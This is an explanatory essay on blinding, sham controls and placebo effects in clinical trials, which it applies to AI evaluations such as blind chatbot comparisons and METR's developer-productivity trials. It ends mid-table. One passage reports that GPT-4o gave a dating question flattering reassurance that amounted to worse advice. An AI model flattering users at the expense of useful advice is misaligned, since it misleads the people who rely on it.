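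Most women who correctly guessed that they had been scratched gave pain as the reason. Pain also misled some of the sham group, since most of the women had not had such a procedure before and didn't know how much it should hurt. A general anaesthetic would have hidden the difference in pain, but Lensen and colleagues considered it impractical for ethical, medical and financial reasons.

The failure probably had little effect on the trials' main result. Unblinding would normally favour the real procedure, yet scratching did not raise the chance of pregnancy. The two groups also behaved similarly, as 24 women in the scratching group and 23 in the sham group broke the protocol, and both groups timed intercourse about equally well. Even a partly successful sham can be better than none. In trials of scratching before IVF that used no sham, fewer women in the control group went on to have an embryo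 transferred. Knowing that they had missed the treatment may have led some women or their doctors to cancel or wait.

Taste can reveal a pill's contents. Webster and colleagues describe a trial of vitamin C for colds in which the real pills were sour and the placebo sweet. Vitamin C seemed to work, but when the investigators analyzed blinded and unblinded participants separately, they found no benefit in the blinded group. Webster and colleagues use participants' guesses about their treatment to argue that the overall result was false. However, the two subgroups left out 105 colds, 42% of the total, and vitamin C appeared to shorten those even more than in the trial as a whole. The difference in taste is a good reason to distrust the trial, but the subgroup results don't prove that belief produced the benefit.

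Psychedelic drugs are an extreme case because a full dose usually changes perception in obvious ways, and someone who takes an inert pill is likely to notice no effect. *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* calls blinding virtually impossible in these trials and recommends measuring participants' expectations and the degree of unblinding. If everyone guesses correctly, both indices are 1 and sum to 2. With the beliefs assumed in Bang's simulation, a useless drug would then appear to help by 0.4 standard deviations, half of which would come from disappointment in the placebo group.

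### When improvement produces the guess

People who get better tend to guess that they had the real treatment, as the stent patients in ORBITA-2 may have done. A correct guess may therefore result from the benefit rather than cause it.

In the scratching trials, Lensen and colleagues asked some women at the end, when they knew whether they were pregnant, to guess which procedure they had received. All nine pregnant women in the scratching group guessed scratching, but so did five of the eight pregnant women in the sham group. Only 37% of the women who were not pregnant, across both groups, guessed scratching. The women seem to have taken pregnancy as a sign that they had received scratching, although scratching hadn't made pregnancy more likely.

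In an invented example of this problem, neither the treatment nor belief in it has any effect, and 50 of the 100 people in each group improve anyway. Of those who improve, 90% guess that they had the real treatment, as do half of those who don't improve. In the treatment group, 70 people guess correctly, and 45 of them (64%) have improved. In the sham group, 30 guess correctly, and only 5 of them (17%) have improved. An investigator who compared only the people who guessed correctly would therefore credit a useless treatment with a benefit of 47 percentage points.

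The spinal manipulation trial has the same difficulty. Gevers-Montoro and colleagues report a markedly larger treatment effect in unblinded participants, meaning those who correctly guessed after four weeks which treatment they had received. The real manipulation used quick thrusts to the most painful part of the spine, while the sham used slower thrusts to the buttocks.

| Average pain at four weeks (0 to 100) | Had real manipulation | Had sham |
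|---|---|---|
| Believed it was real | 15.5 (38 people) | 22.5 (35 people) |
| Believed it was a sham | 19.5 (11 people) | 42.4 (14 people) |

The top left and bottom right cells, which hold the people who guessed their treatment correctly, differ by 26.9 points, and the other two cells, which hold those who guessed wrongly, differ by 3.0. In both comparisons, belief changes along with treatment. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* proposes comparing people who held the same belief, which here means reading along the rows. Manipulation then leads by 7.0 points among people who believed their treatment was real and by 22.9 among those who believed it was a sham.

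That is a fairer comparison, but people still formed their own beliefs rather than being assigned them. In the sham group, about 91% of those whose pain had fallen by at least 25 points believed the treatment was real, compared with 54% of the rest. The 42.4 in the bottom right cell may be high because doubting the treatment made pain worse, or because people still in pain began to doubt it. Gevers-Montoro and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell which came first. In the real group, improvement made little difference to the guesses, perhaps because the joints cracked whether or not the treatment helped.

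Regrouping participants by their random assignment gives averages of 16.4 and 28.2, a difference of about 12 points. Their guesses help estimate how much belief might have inflated this difference. About 78% of the real group and 71% of the sham group believed they had received real manipulation. Even if belief caused the whole 20-point gap within the sham group, the 6-point difference in the share of believers would explain only 0.06 × 20, or about 1.2 points. The trial was small, and using the upper end of the confidence interval for the imbalance would raise this to nearly 5 points, but belief alone seems unlikely to account for all 12.

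The best-known comparison of patients' believed and actual treatment comes from the trial that transplanted fetal tissue into the brains of people with Parkinson's disease. Probst and colleagues report no significant difference between transplant and sham on the trial's main measure, a rating of change after a year (P = 0.62). In *Effects of Perceived Treatment on Quality of Life and Medical Outcomes*, McRae, Cherin and colleagues (2004) followed 30 of the 40 patients, 12 with the transplant and 18 with the sham. They found only two differences or changes over time when they grouped patients by actual treatment. When they regrouped them by the operation each patient believed they had received, they found many, all favouring those who believed they had the transplant.

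McRae and colleagues concluded that the placebo effect was very strong. Medical staff who didn't know the assignments gave similar ratings, so patients who believed they had received the transplant weren't just reporting improvement to please the investigators. But the improvement could also have caused the belief, because patients whose disease happened to ease would have looked better to the staff and had good reason to think they had received the transplant. Belief may well have helped, since nearly every difference in outcome tracked it, but a study of 30 people who formed their own beliefs can't show how much. To measure that, investigators would have to assign beliefs at random, as in the balanced placebo design. Recording beliefs shortly after surgery would be a weaker test, but it would at least establish that they came before the improvement.

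### The dispute over late guesses

If people who improve tend to guess "real" because they improved, an effective treatment will distort a late test of blinding even if the sham is perfect. Suppose that 80% of a treatment group and 40% of a sham group improve, and that people guess as in the invented example above. The indices are then 0.64 for the treatment group and −0.32 for the sham group, which sum to 0.32. Webster and colleagues quote the statistician Stephen Senn, who argued that a successful double-blind trial should produce "unblinding through efficacy".

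Sackett went further and called testing for blindness a "mug's game". His example was a stroke prevention trial of aspirin and sulfinpyrazone. The clinicians expected sulfinpyrazone to work better, so they guessed that patients who did well were taking it. Aspirin turned out to be the better drug. Their guesses reflected their theories about the drugs and the patients' progress, not a failure of blinding.

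CONSORT, the main guideline for reporting trials, once included an item on reporting any test of blinding but later dropped it. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* calls for a description of how investigators achieved the blinding, including how closely the treatments matched in appearance, taste and smell. *Do randomized clinical trials with inadequate blinding report enhanced placebo effects* argues that dropping the item made it harder to learn how expectations shape results. *TIDieR-Placebo*, a checklist for describing shams, calls for the results of any test of blinding but notes that a poor result doesn't make a trial invalid.

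Webster and colleagues reply to Sackett that a mistaken belief can still bias a trial if it is more common in one group. They are right, but a guess made late in the trial can't show whether the belief formed early enough to affect the outcome. They recommend reporting any test of blinding and asking people why they guessed as they did, which seems better than collecting nothing.

Asking people too often which treatment they think they received might make them suspicious. Lensen and colleagues found little sign that the timing of the question mattered much. They randomly assigned women to guess within about two weeks or after three months. The indices were 0.60 and 0.19 for the early guesses and 0.41 and 0.27 for the late ones, and 75% of the women who guessed twice gave the same answer. But few women became pregnant, so most had no striking outcome that might have changed their guess. In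 a trial of an effective painkiller, late guesses would probably differ more from early ones.

It therefore makes sense to judge the sham by the early guess and to treat the late guess as a description of what people had come to believe. Neither guess should be used to decide whom to include in the main analysis.

### Guessing which model wrote an answer

The same check works for comparisons of AI models whose names are hidden. After people vote, and before the software shows them the names, researchers can ask them which model they think wrote each answer, how sure they are and what they based their guess on. Asking before the vote would prompt people to look for clues. Asking regularly would too, so it is better to ask after only a small random share of votes.

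How often random guesses are right depends on the number of options. If voters know that the two models are X and Y, random guessing is right half the time and gives a Bang index of 0. If they choose from six possible models for each answer, random guessing is right one time in six and gives an index of −0.67, even though the blinding held. With more than two options, investigators should report the share of correct guesses next to the share expected by chance.

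Experts may be worse at recognising what they are judging than they think. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues include a 2014 experiment in which renowned soloists played new and old violins. The soloists made 64 guesses about an instrument's age, and 33 were right. They also include a 2023 trial in which cardiologists reviewed initial readings by either an AI or a sonographer, a specialist in ultrasound scans. The cardiologists said they didn't know the source of about 43% of the readings. When they guessed, they were right 57% of the time. The indices were 0.07 for the AI's readings and 0.09 for the sonographers'. Both were reliably above zero because there were nearly 3,500 readings, but they were too small to matter much unless the cardiologists strongly favoured one source.

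A medical reading has a fixed form, which leaves little room for style. Chatbots' answers can differ in length, layout, stock phrases and willingness to refuse, so their regular users may guess the source more accurately than the cardiologists did. Investigators should measure this with their own prompts and voters, because a result for one pair of models may not apply to another.

They can then report the votes by guess. In this invented example, voters know that they are comparing X with Y:

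| Which answer voters thought was X's | Votes | Share won by X |
|---|---|---|
| The right one | 300 | 70% |
| The wrong one | 200 | 40% |
| Don't know | 500 | 55% |
| All | 1,000 | 56.5% |

The index is (300 − 200) / 1,000 = 0.1. Voters seem to favour whichever answer they think is X's by 15 percentage points, so recognition could account for 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 percentage points of X's share. Without that effect, X would win 55% of votes, and its lead would fall from about 45 rating points to 35.

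This is the most that recognition would explain on these figures, because voters may have based their guesses on their votes. Admirers of X may decide that the answer they liked must be X's, just as the clinicians credited sulfinpyrazone with the good results. To check whether voters could recognise X, investigators can show the same pairs of answers to other people and ask them only to identify the models. If this second group does no better than chance, voters probably weren't recognising X, whatever they said afterwards. The second group needs to include regular users of both models, who are the most likely to recognise them.

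Investigators can also train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to identify which model wrote an answer, then test it on prompts it hasn't seen. If a good classifier does barely better than chance, voters are unlikely to recognise the models from single answers. High accuracy is harder to interpret, because a classifier can use small differences in word frequency that no reader would notice. Running it again on answers without headings, lists and bold text shows how much its accuracy depends on formatting. When a language model does the grading, investigators should also ask it to identify which model wrote each answer, since it may pick up patterns that people miss.

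Removing the clues can also remove the style that people want to judge, as in the website's blind test of GPT-4o against GPT-5. In such cases, it is better to leave the answers unedited and publish people's guesses about which model wrote each answer along with their votes.

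## Choosing controls and outcomes when users cannot be blinded

Programmers can tell when they are working without AI, whatever label or imitation they are given. Investigators can still reduce bias by giving the control group a plausible alternative, having the results judged by someone who doesn't know which group produced them, measuring something that doesn't depend on the user's opinion, and recording people's expectations beforehand.

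### A plausible alternative for the control group

An active comparator is a plausible alternative that investigators give the control group so that both groups expect help. Suppose a company tests a chatbot for low mood. If the control group only joins a waiting list, the chatbot's apparent benefit will include the effects of users' hopes, the daily attention, and any disappointment among the people waiting. If the control group gets a well-made self-help app with the same daily check-ins, much of this cancels out.

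People may still expect more from a chatbot than from an app. Investigators can check by asking both groups how much help they expect, after they have seen what they will use but before they start. If the answers differ, the comparator has not equalised expectations. Adjusting for the difference helps only partly, because people who expect more help may also differ in other ways.

The app may also work, so a tie could mean that both products helped or that neither did. Trials that compared knee surgery with exercise had the same problem.

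A good comparator for software is often the same product without the part under test. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Google researchers Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared three chatbots that help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. All three ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and looked the same in the Google Health app. Two followed a structured plan, one with standard replies and the other with shorter ones. They asked about the patient's situation, explained what was likely to happen at the visit, gave health information, suggested questions for the clinician and wrote a summary. The control chatbot had only brief instructions to answer health questions, avoid diagnosing or prescribing, and keep a summary.

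Participants couldn't see these instructions, so they had no obvious reason to expect more from one chatbot than another. The trial therefore gives a fairly direct estimate of what the structured plan adds. Tan and colleagues also conclude that chatbots can help patients prepare, but everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial did not test whether using one is better than writing a few questions on paper.

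Dropout is a bigger concern. The team randomised 5,960 adults, one in five of them to the control chatbot, but only 1,656 used the chatbot they were assigned. The team then excluded conversations that were empty, were not about health, did not start from the study's entry point, or came from ineligible people. This left 866 conversations from 802 people.

The analysis included 50% of the people who started in the structured groups and 42% of those who started in the control group, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. A chatbot that begins by asking about the appointment may turn a vague greeting into a health conversation, which is then included in the analysis. The structured groups could therefore have kept some less motivated people, while the control group lost similar people. That would probably make the structured chatbots look worse, but other patterns of loss could favour them.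 The remaining groups also differed in the visits they were preparing for, with specialist appointments making up 35.2% of the structured conversations and 22.7% of the control ones.

| Share giving a positive rating | Structured chatbots | Control chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Participants: felt prepared | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| Participants: confident about what to ask | 81.4% | 67.1% |
| Participants: satisfied | 74.0% | 62.0% |
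| Clinicians: comprehensive at every step | 67.2% | 50.6% |
| Clinicians: suited to the patient | 98.9% | 90.4% |
| Clinicians: medically safe at every step | 93.7% | 96.4% |

The trial's primary outcome was participants' ratings, collected in surveys after 460 conversations. The 16.8-point gap in feeling prepared has a margin of error of about 12 points. The gap may partly reflect presentation, since a chatbot that works through a plan can make people feel prepared whether or not their appointment goes better.

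A follow-up survey two weeks later came closer to measuring what happened at the appointment, but only 59 respondents had seen a clinician by then. Of these, 71.7% of the structured group and 69.2% of the control group (nine of 13 people) said they had raised the topics they had prepared. With so few people in the control group, the survey provides very little evidence about any difference.

### Judges who do not know the groups

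Blinding the assessors keeps their hopes from affecting the scores. Participants who know what they have received may still behave differently, for example by trying harder or giving up sooner.

In the visit-preparation trial, three primary care doctors rated 272 completed conversations without being told the study's design or which model had produced the replies. However, the rating form covered the same five steps that the structured chatbots were instructed to follow, and the control chatbot had no such instructions for most of them. Even an impartial doctor could therefore give the structured chatbots higher marks for following their instructions. A form written by someone who hadn't seen those instructions would be a better test.

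Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between the doctors' ratings and the participants', and concluded that satisfaction is not a proxy for clinical quality. The conclusion is probably right, but the analysis supports it less strongly than it seems to. The team tested whether each correlation was stronger than 0.30, so a real correlation of 0.25 would normally have counted as nonsignificant. The doctors also gave most conversations high marks on most measures, which left little variation for the participants' ratings to correlate with.

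Assessors can also grade finished work, such as a report or a computer program, instead of the conversation that produced it. Someone else should first remove any mention of the tool and put the work from both groups in random order. Assessors may still recognise AI-written text, as voters can.

Researchers often don't blind their assessors even when they could. *Navigating blinding challenges in complex intervention trials* (Yonis, Dean and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 103 trials of complex medical tests and the treatments that followed them. Only 22% reported blinding the assessors, although the reviewers judged that about 66% could have done so. In Yonis and colleagues' survey of 63 British trial researchers, 41 said that blinding assessors was often feasible, and 33 named limited resources as a primary obstacle.

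Leaving out blinding can greatly exaggerate a treatment's benefit on subjective outcomes. In another analysis that Yonis and colleagues cite, odds ratios for these outcomes were on average 0.64 times as large in unblinded trials as in blinded ones. A treatment that reduced the odds of a bad outcome by 20% in blinded trials would appear to reduce them by about 49% in unblinded ones (1 − 0.80 × 0.64). The confidence interval for the 0.64 figure runs from 0.43 to 0.96, so the average exaggeration could be much smaller or larger.

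### Outcomes that do not depend on opinion

An asthma trial shows what an objective outcome can add. In *Active Albuterol or Placebo, Sham Acupuncture, or No Intervention in Asthma*, Wechsler, Kelley and colleagues (2011) randomised 46 patients, 39 of whom completed the study. Over 12 visits, each patient received each of four conditions three times, in random order: an inhaler with albuterol (a drug that opens the airways), a placebo inhaler, sham acupuncture and no treatment.

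At each visit, staff measured how much air the patient could force out in one second, once before treatment and then every 20 minutes for two hours. Patients also rated the improvement in their symptoms from 0 to 10, and the team converted these ratings to percentages.

| | Albuterol | Placebo inhaler | Sham acupuncture | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in air forced out in one second | 20.1% | 7.5% | 7.3% | 7.1% |
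| Improvement that patients reported | 50% | 45% | 46% | 21% |
| Patients who thought the treatment was real | 73% | 66% | 85% | Not applicable |

Patients reported 29 points more relief with albuterol than with no treatment, but only 5 points more than with the placebo inhaler. An investigator with no placebo group would have credited the drug with nearly six times as much relief as it added to the placebo. The choice of control hardly mattered for lung function, where albuterol's advantage was 13.0 points over no treatment and 12.6 over the placebo inhaler.

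Objective outcomes are therefore very useful when investigators cannot build a sham. If expectation barely affects a measurement, an untreated control group is nearly as good as a placebo group. Investigators still need a control group, because lung function rose by about 7% without any treatment. Ordinary variation or repeating the test could explain that rise.

Wechsler and colleagues admitted only patients whose lungs had already responded to albuterol, so the drug was expected to open their airways. The trial tested whether the patients' reports would reflect this, and they mostly didn't. The drug may still have added some relief. Its 5-point advantage over the placebo inhaler had a P value of 0.12, which implies a confidence interval from about 1 point in the placebo's favour to 11 in the drug's.

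The rating scale also weakened the reports, because the team had made it up for this trial and patients couldn't use it to say they felt worse. Wechsler and colleagues thought politeness was an unlikely explanation for the placebo results, because untreated patients reported some improvement too. But people may feel more obliged to report relief to someone who has just treated them, so politeness could still account for part of the gap between 21% and 45%.

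An objective measurement can also depend on effort. People who expect to do well may blow harder in a breathing test or walk faster in a timed test like Moseley's. This effect may be small in short computer tasks, because in the sham AI experiments, belief in the system raised people's expectations far more than their performance.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

Time is an obvious objective outcome for many kinds of work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that used it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the trial between February and June 2025 with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years.

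The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Change in time with AI allowed | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
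| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| Developers' belief after the study | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 119 minutes |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured slowdown is 2% to 39%. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off than the developers, predicting that AI would cut the time by 39% and 38%, respectively.

Because the researchers recorded the developers' expectations beforehand, they could see how little using the tools had changed them. The final estimate of 20% was close to the original 24%, so most of it may have been expectation carried over. The researchers also used the forecasts to adjust the result for task difficulty. By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder, and a simple comparison of average times gave a 34% slowdown. The adjustment reduced this to 19%.

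Recording expectations doesn't stop them from changing what people do. Becker and colleagues list excessive optimism about AI as one of five likely causes of the slowdown, since developers who expect help may keep using a tool that slows them down.

The times were not fully objective either, because the developers reported their own hours. But the researchers had screen recordings of most of the work and examined 143 hours of them in detail. If anything, developers who liked AI would probably have reported too little time for the AI tasks, which would have hidden a slowdown. Recording the minutes spent on a task is also easier than judging how long it would have taken some other way.

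The developers may have been responding to a benefit that completion times did not capture. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they spent a smaller share of their time writing code. Someone could reasonably accept slower work if it were easier, but ease and speed are different benefits, and a trial needs to measure them separately.

The same trial would have shown a large gain if it had measured lines of code, which is also an objective outcome. Developers wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work on the tasks where AI was allowed. AI can make code longer without making it do more, so Becker and colleagues fixed the tasks in advance and measured how long developers took to finish them.

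### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) call the trial's data an unreliable signal of how much AI now helps. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among the original developers (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new ones (15% less to 9% more).

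The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, and the trial probably lost people who expected the most from the tools. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which likely made this worse. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI reduces seven of them to nine hours each and the other three to two hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 69, a saving of 31%. If the developer keeps the three tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 10%, and adding more developers like this one won't change that. Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the tasks in the trial.

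Losing tasks after assignment is worse, because it can bias the comparison. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people gave up on the hardest ones, working without AI would look faster than it is. Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long either task took.

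Selection affected the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. The 19% slowdown therefore applies to tasks that developers were willing to do by hand, which may have been the ones where AI would have helped least.

METR (2026) considers its new estimates a likely lower bound on the real speed-up. It seems right about the direction of the bias, but the confidence intervals are too wide for either estimate to serve as a firm minimum.

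An active comparator avoids much of the problem, because nobody has to work without AI. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same fine-tuning script, which trains an existing AI model further, run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

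This design prevents participants from choosing tasks that suit them, and a computer can time the script without asking anyone's opinion. But the pilot covered only one task, and it measured the gain from switching from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, not the gain over working without AI. The total speed-up with Fable 5 would be 1.8 times if Opus 4.6 made no difference on this task, but roughly 3.6 times if Opus 4.6 already made people twice as fast.

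### What holds for current tools

The 2025 slowdown is a poor guide to current tools because it was measured with models that newer ones have long since overtaken, and with experts working on large projects they already knew well. By February 2026, METR thought developers were probably getting more of a speed-up than a year earlier, and the November pilot shows a further large gain on at least one task. Current tools very probably make many programmers faster than they would be without AI, but METR's trials don't establish by how much.

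Survey respondents report large gains from AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked, in three different ways, how much more value people produced with AI, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for extra tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as building a polished dashboard when a simple chart would have been enough.

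METR suspects that these answers are too high. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, reported smaller gains in value than any other group, though they may also do work that AI helps with less. Seven respondents put the gain in value at ten times or more in at least two answers. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

Company records provide outcomes that don't depend on people's opinions. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events from 718 firms that had adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both coding assistants and more independent AI agents raised coding productivity, but only part of the gain carried through to the software that firms produced. With agents, colleagues took longer to review code and sent more of it back for changes.

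The firms chose when to adopt AI, so this is weaker evidence of causation than a randomised trial, but it suggests that investigators should count the time of everyone involved. METR's 2025 trial included the time developers spent revising their code after review, but not the time their reviewers spent reading it.

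## Reading the result, and deciding whether relief from expectation counts

A study that finds no significant difference between a treatment and a sham may have shown that the treatment is useless, or it may have been too small to tell. To find out which, readers need the confidence interval around the difference as well as the P value.

### Ruling out a benefit that matters

In equivalence testing, investigators set the minimal important difference before they see the results, then check whether the confidence interval excludes it. In the invented results below, the minimal important difference is a 10-point reduction in pain on a 100-point scale.

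| Advantage over the sham | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | −4 to 8 | Any benefit is too small to matter |
| 2 points | −12 to 16 | The study can't tell |
| 5 points | 1 to 9 | The treatment helps, but not enough to matter |
| 16 points | 11 to 21 | The treatment helps enough to matter |

The first two results have the same estimate and neither is statistically significant, but only the first rules out a worthwhile benefit.

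Moseley and colleagues applied the method to their knee trial, comparing each operation with the sham on six scales at seven follow-up visits. The interval excluded the minimal important difference in 72 of the 84 comparisons. For each scale, they set that difference at the midpoint of several estimates. Some estimates came from earlier studies and some from the trial's own data, so the team can't have fixed the exact thresholds beforehand.

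The thresholds were also fairly high. The one for knee pain, 13.5 points, is more than half a standard deviation. The two-year difference between débridement and the sham had a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so the result rules out a benefit of 13.5 points but not one of 7. Someone who thinks 7 points is worth an operation could fairly say this comparison leaves the question open.

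The investigators also tested only for benefit. On the scale of general arthritis pain, where a 10-point difference mattered, the confidence interval for débridement at two years ran from 7.7 points in its favour to 10.8 against it. That excludes an important benefit but not an important harm, and strict equivalence requires excluding both.

### How many people, or how many votes

Investigators can work out beforehand how many people they need. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

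People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance and the 0.84 to 80% power, or an 80% chance of a significant result if the true difference is d. To detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, a study needs 2 × 7.84 / 0.09, or about 174 people per group. Halving d quadruples the number of people needed. If one person in ten is likely to drop out, the study should start with about 194 per group.

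The same 174 people per group also give an 80% chance of ruling out a benefit of 0.3 if the treatment does nothing. Ruling out a harm of that size as well takes about 234 people per group.

Moseley's team designed its trial to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.55 standard deviations in bodily pain between the sham group and the two surgical groups combined. By the same calculation, the trial had only about a 40% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

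For votes between two assistants, the formula becomes:

Decisive votes = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (p − 0.5)²

Here p is the winner's true share, and 0.25 is the variance of a single vote between two evenly matched assistants. It takes about 196 votes to tell 60% from an even split. GPT-4o won 52.7% of the votes in Surge AI's blind test against GPT-5, and telling that share from an even split takes about 2,700 votes. With the votes it had, the test had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a lead of that size.

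Both formulas assume that observations are independent. If each person casts m votes, and two votes by the same person correlate at r, the required number of votes is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × r. With ten votes each and a correlation of 0.1, the requirement rises from 2,700 votes to about 5,100.

### What each pattern of results permits

In this table, "no important difference" means that the interval excludes the minimal important difference, not just that the result was nonsignificant.

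| Names shown | Names hidden | Names hidden, adjusted for style | What investigators can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leads | No important difference | Not needed | A's name or reputation produced the lead |
| A leads | A leads | No important difference | People prefer A's style, and the votes don't show that its content is better |
| A leads | A leads | A leads | Neither the name nor the measured style explains the lead, so A's content is probably better |
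| No important difference | A leads | Either result | A's reputation was hiding an advantage |
| A leads | Interval too wide | Interval too wide | The study can't say where the lead came from |

A lead can be significant when people see the names and not significant when they don't, even if hiding the names changed nothing. Suppose A leads by 0.40 standard deviations with the names shown (interval 0.10 to 0.70) and by 0.20 with them hidden (−0.10 to 0.50). Only the first lead is significant, but the difference between the two is 0.20, with an interval from about −0.22 to 0.62, which includes zero. Investigators who want to claim that blinding shrank a lead have to test the shrinkage itself, which takes many more people. An 80% chance of detecting a shrinkage of 0.3 standard deviations requires four groups of about 349 people, four times the total needed to detect a lead of 0.3 in a single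 comparison with the same power.

The third pattern doesn't prove that A's content is better. One of Surge AI's evaluators, who had asked about a lack of success at dating, preferred GPT-5's answer because GPT-4o's offered only reassurance, without constructive feedback. GPT-5 had suggested, among other things, asking trusted friends. GPT-4o's more flattering answer gave worse advice, so someone who can recognise a wrong answer needs to check even a lead that survives adjustment.

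Surgical trials show a similar pattern when an operation beats no treatment but not a sham. Such a result counts against the operation, but patients may still have gained something from the experience of having surgery. Researchers disagree about whether that gain exists and, if it does, how much it is worth.

### The case for using expectation

*Justice for Placebo* argues that doctors should regard placebos as valid therapies, not as fake treatments. People with chronic pain want less pain, and on this view it doesn't matter whether a drug or a belief relieves it. The review did not formally assess the quality of its studies. It also raises the question of whether offering sham surgery is less ethical than continuing riskier operations that work no better. This overlooks the option of doing neither, since both groups might have improved just as much without any procedure.

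Better support comes from experiments that add expectation to a working drug. *Justice for Placebo* describes one in which 42 patients recovering from chest surgery received the same morphine infusion, but only some of them knew when it began. An hour later, those who knew reported less pain. A doctor can use this effect just by telling patients what they are getting.

Open-label placebos are an attempt to avoid deception. A doctor or researcher gives people an inert pill, spray or injection and tells them that it is inert. Most trials also try to raise hopes by telling people that placebos can be powerful, that the body may respond automatically, and that they don't need to believe in the treatment but should take it faithfully.

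*Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) pooled 60 randomised trials with 4,648 participants. Open-label placebos beat the control conditions by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. The advantage was 0.38 when participants received a hopeful explanation and 0.11 when they did not, but only eight comparisons had no such explanation, and chance could explain the difference.

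In most of these trials, the control group got nothing extra and knew it. Seven trials instead gave the control group the same inert substance with a technical explanation that raised no hopes, so in effect only the label differed. The open-label placebo group still did better by 0.50. Disappointment at being left out can't easily explain that result, but polite reporting can, since only the open-label placebo group had heard that it was supposed to feel better.

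Every one of these trials would have counted as high risk under the standard tool for judging bias, because participants knew their group and often scored their own outcomes. Fendel and colleagues overrode that part of the rating, as earlier reviews had done, reasoning that knowing about the placebo is how it works. That describes the treatment fairly, but it doesn't make participants' reports more reliable.

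They also found a larger effect in patients (0.47) than in healthy volunteers (0.29), and suggest that patients have more room to improve. Part of the reason may be that a larger share of outcomes was self-reported in the patient trials (29 of 34) than in the trials of healthy volunteers (84 of 145).

Ashar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Label Placebo Injection for Chronic Back Pain With Functional Neuroimaging*, randomised 101 adults to usual care alone or usual care plus one injection of salt water under the skin where their back hurt most. Before the injection, patients watched two videos and talked with a sympathetic doctor, who explained that the salt water contained no drug but that placebos can cause the body to release its own painkillers.

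A month later, pain was 0.61 points lower in the injection group than in the usual-care group, on a scale from 0 to 10. Among those who returned, 45% of the injection group and 38% of the usual-care group reported at least 30% less pain. After a year, pain did not differ significantly between the groups, but the interval (from 0.80 standard deviations in favour of the injection to 0.12 against it) is too wide to exclude a lasting benefit.

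The injection group reported less depression, anger and disturbed sleep over the year, although none of these had clearly differed between the groups at one month. Ashar and colleagues suggest that small improvements in sleep and mood reinforced each other. That could be true, but the usual-care group had more missing data by then, and everyone had answered an advertisement for a mind-body treatment.

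Some researchers want doctors to use placebo effects more. Caliskan, Bingel and Kunkel (2024), in *Translating knowledge on placebo and nocebo effects into clinical practice*, recommend addressing patients' expectations and past experiences as part of treatment. Faria, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the therapeutic potential in clinical settings*, introduce a collection of studies on how to do this. In one of the studies, patients interviewed about open-label placebos were interested but ambivalent, and would consider a placebo only from a clinician they trusted.

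*Updating UK clinical guidelines to incorporate the placebo effect in peri-operative care* is more cautious. It describes a trial in which open-label placebos reduced daily morphine use after spinal surgery by 30% over 17 days, without a significant difference in average pain. This is one of the more useful results, because taking less morphine is a benefit in itself if patients aren't in more pain. The article still calls the evidence too limited for guidelines, and rules out secret placebos because patients can't consent to a treatment the doctor has lied about.

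### The case that the effect is small

Belief in powerful placebos owes much to Henry Beecher, who in 1955 estimated from 15 trials that placebos could account for up to 35% of the effect of treatment. *Evidence for placebo effects on physical but not on biochemical outcome parameters* describes how Kienle and Kiene re-examined the literature in 1997 and attributed most of the reported effects to spontaneous improvement, other treatment and regression to the mean.

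Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and Peter Gøtzsche, who also worked on Krogsbøll's review, then collected trials that randomised people to placebo or no treatment. The latest version of their Cochrane review, *Placebo interventions for all clinical conditions*, has data from 202 trials covering 60 conditions. They found that placebos had no important effects in general, but had a modest average effect on patient-reported outcomes, especially pain and nausea.

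| Advantage of placebo, in standard deviations (95% interval) | Reported by participants | Measured by others |
|---|---|---|
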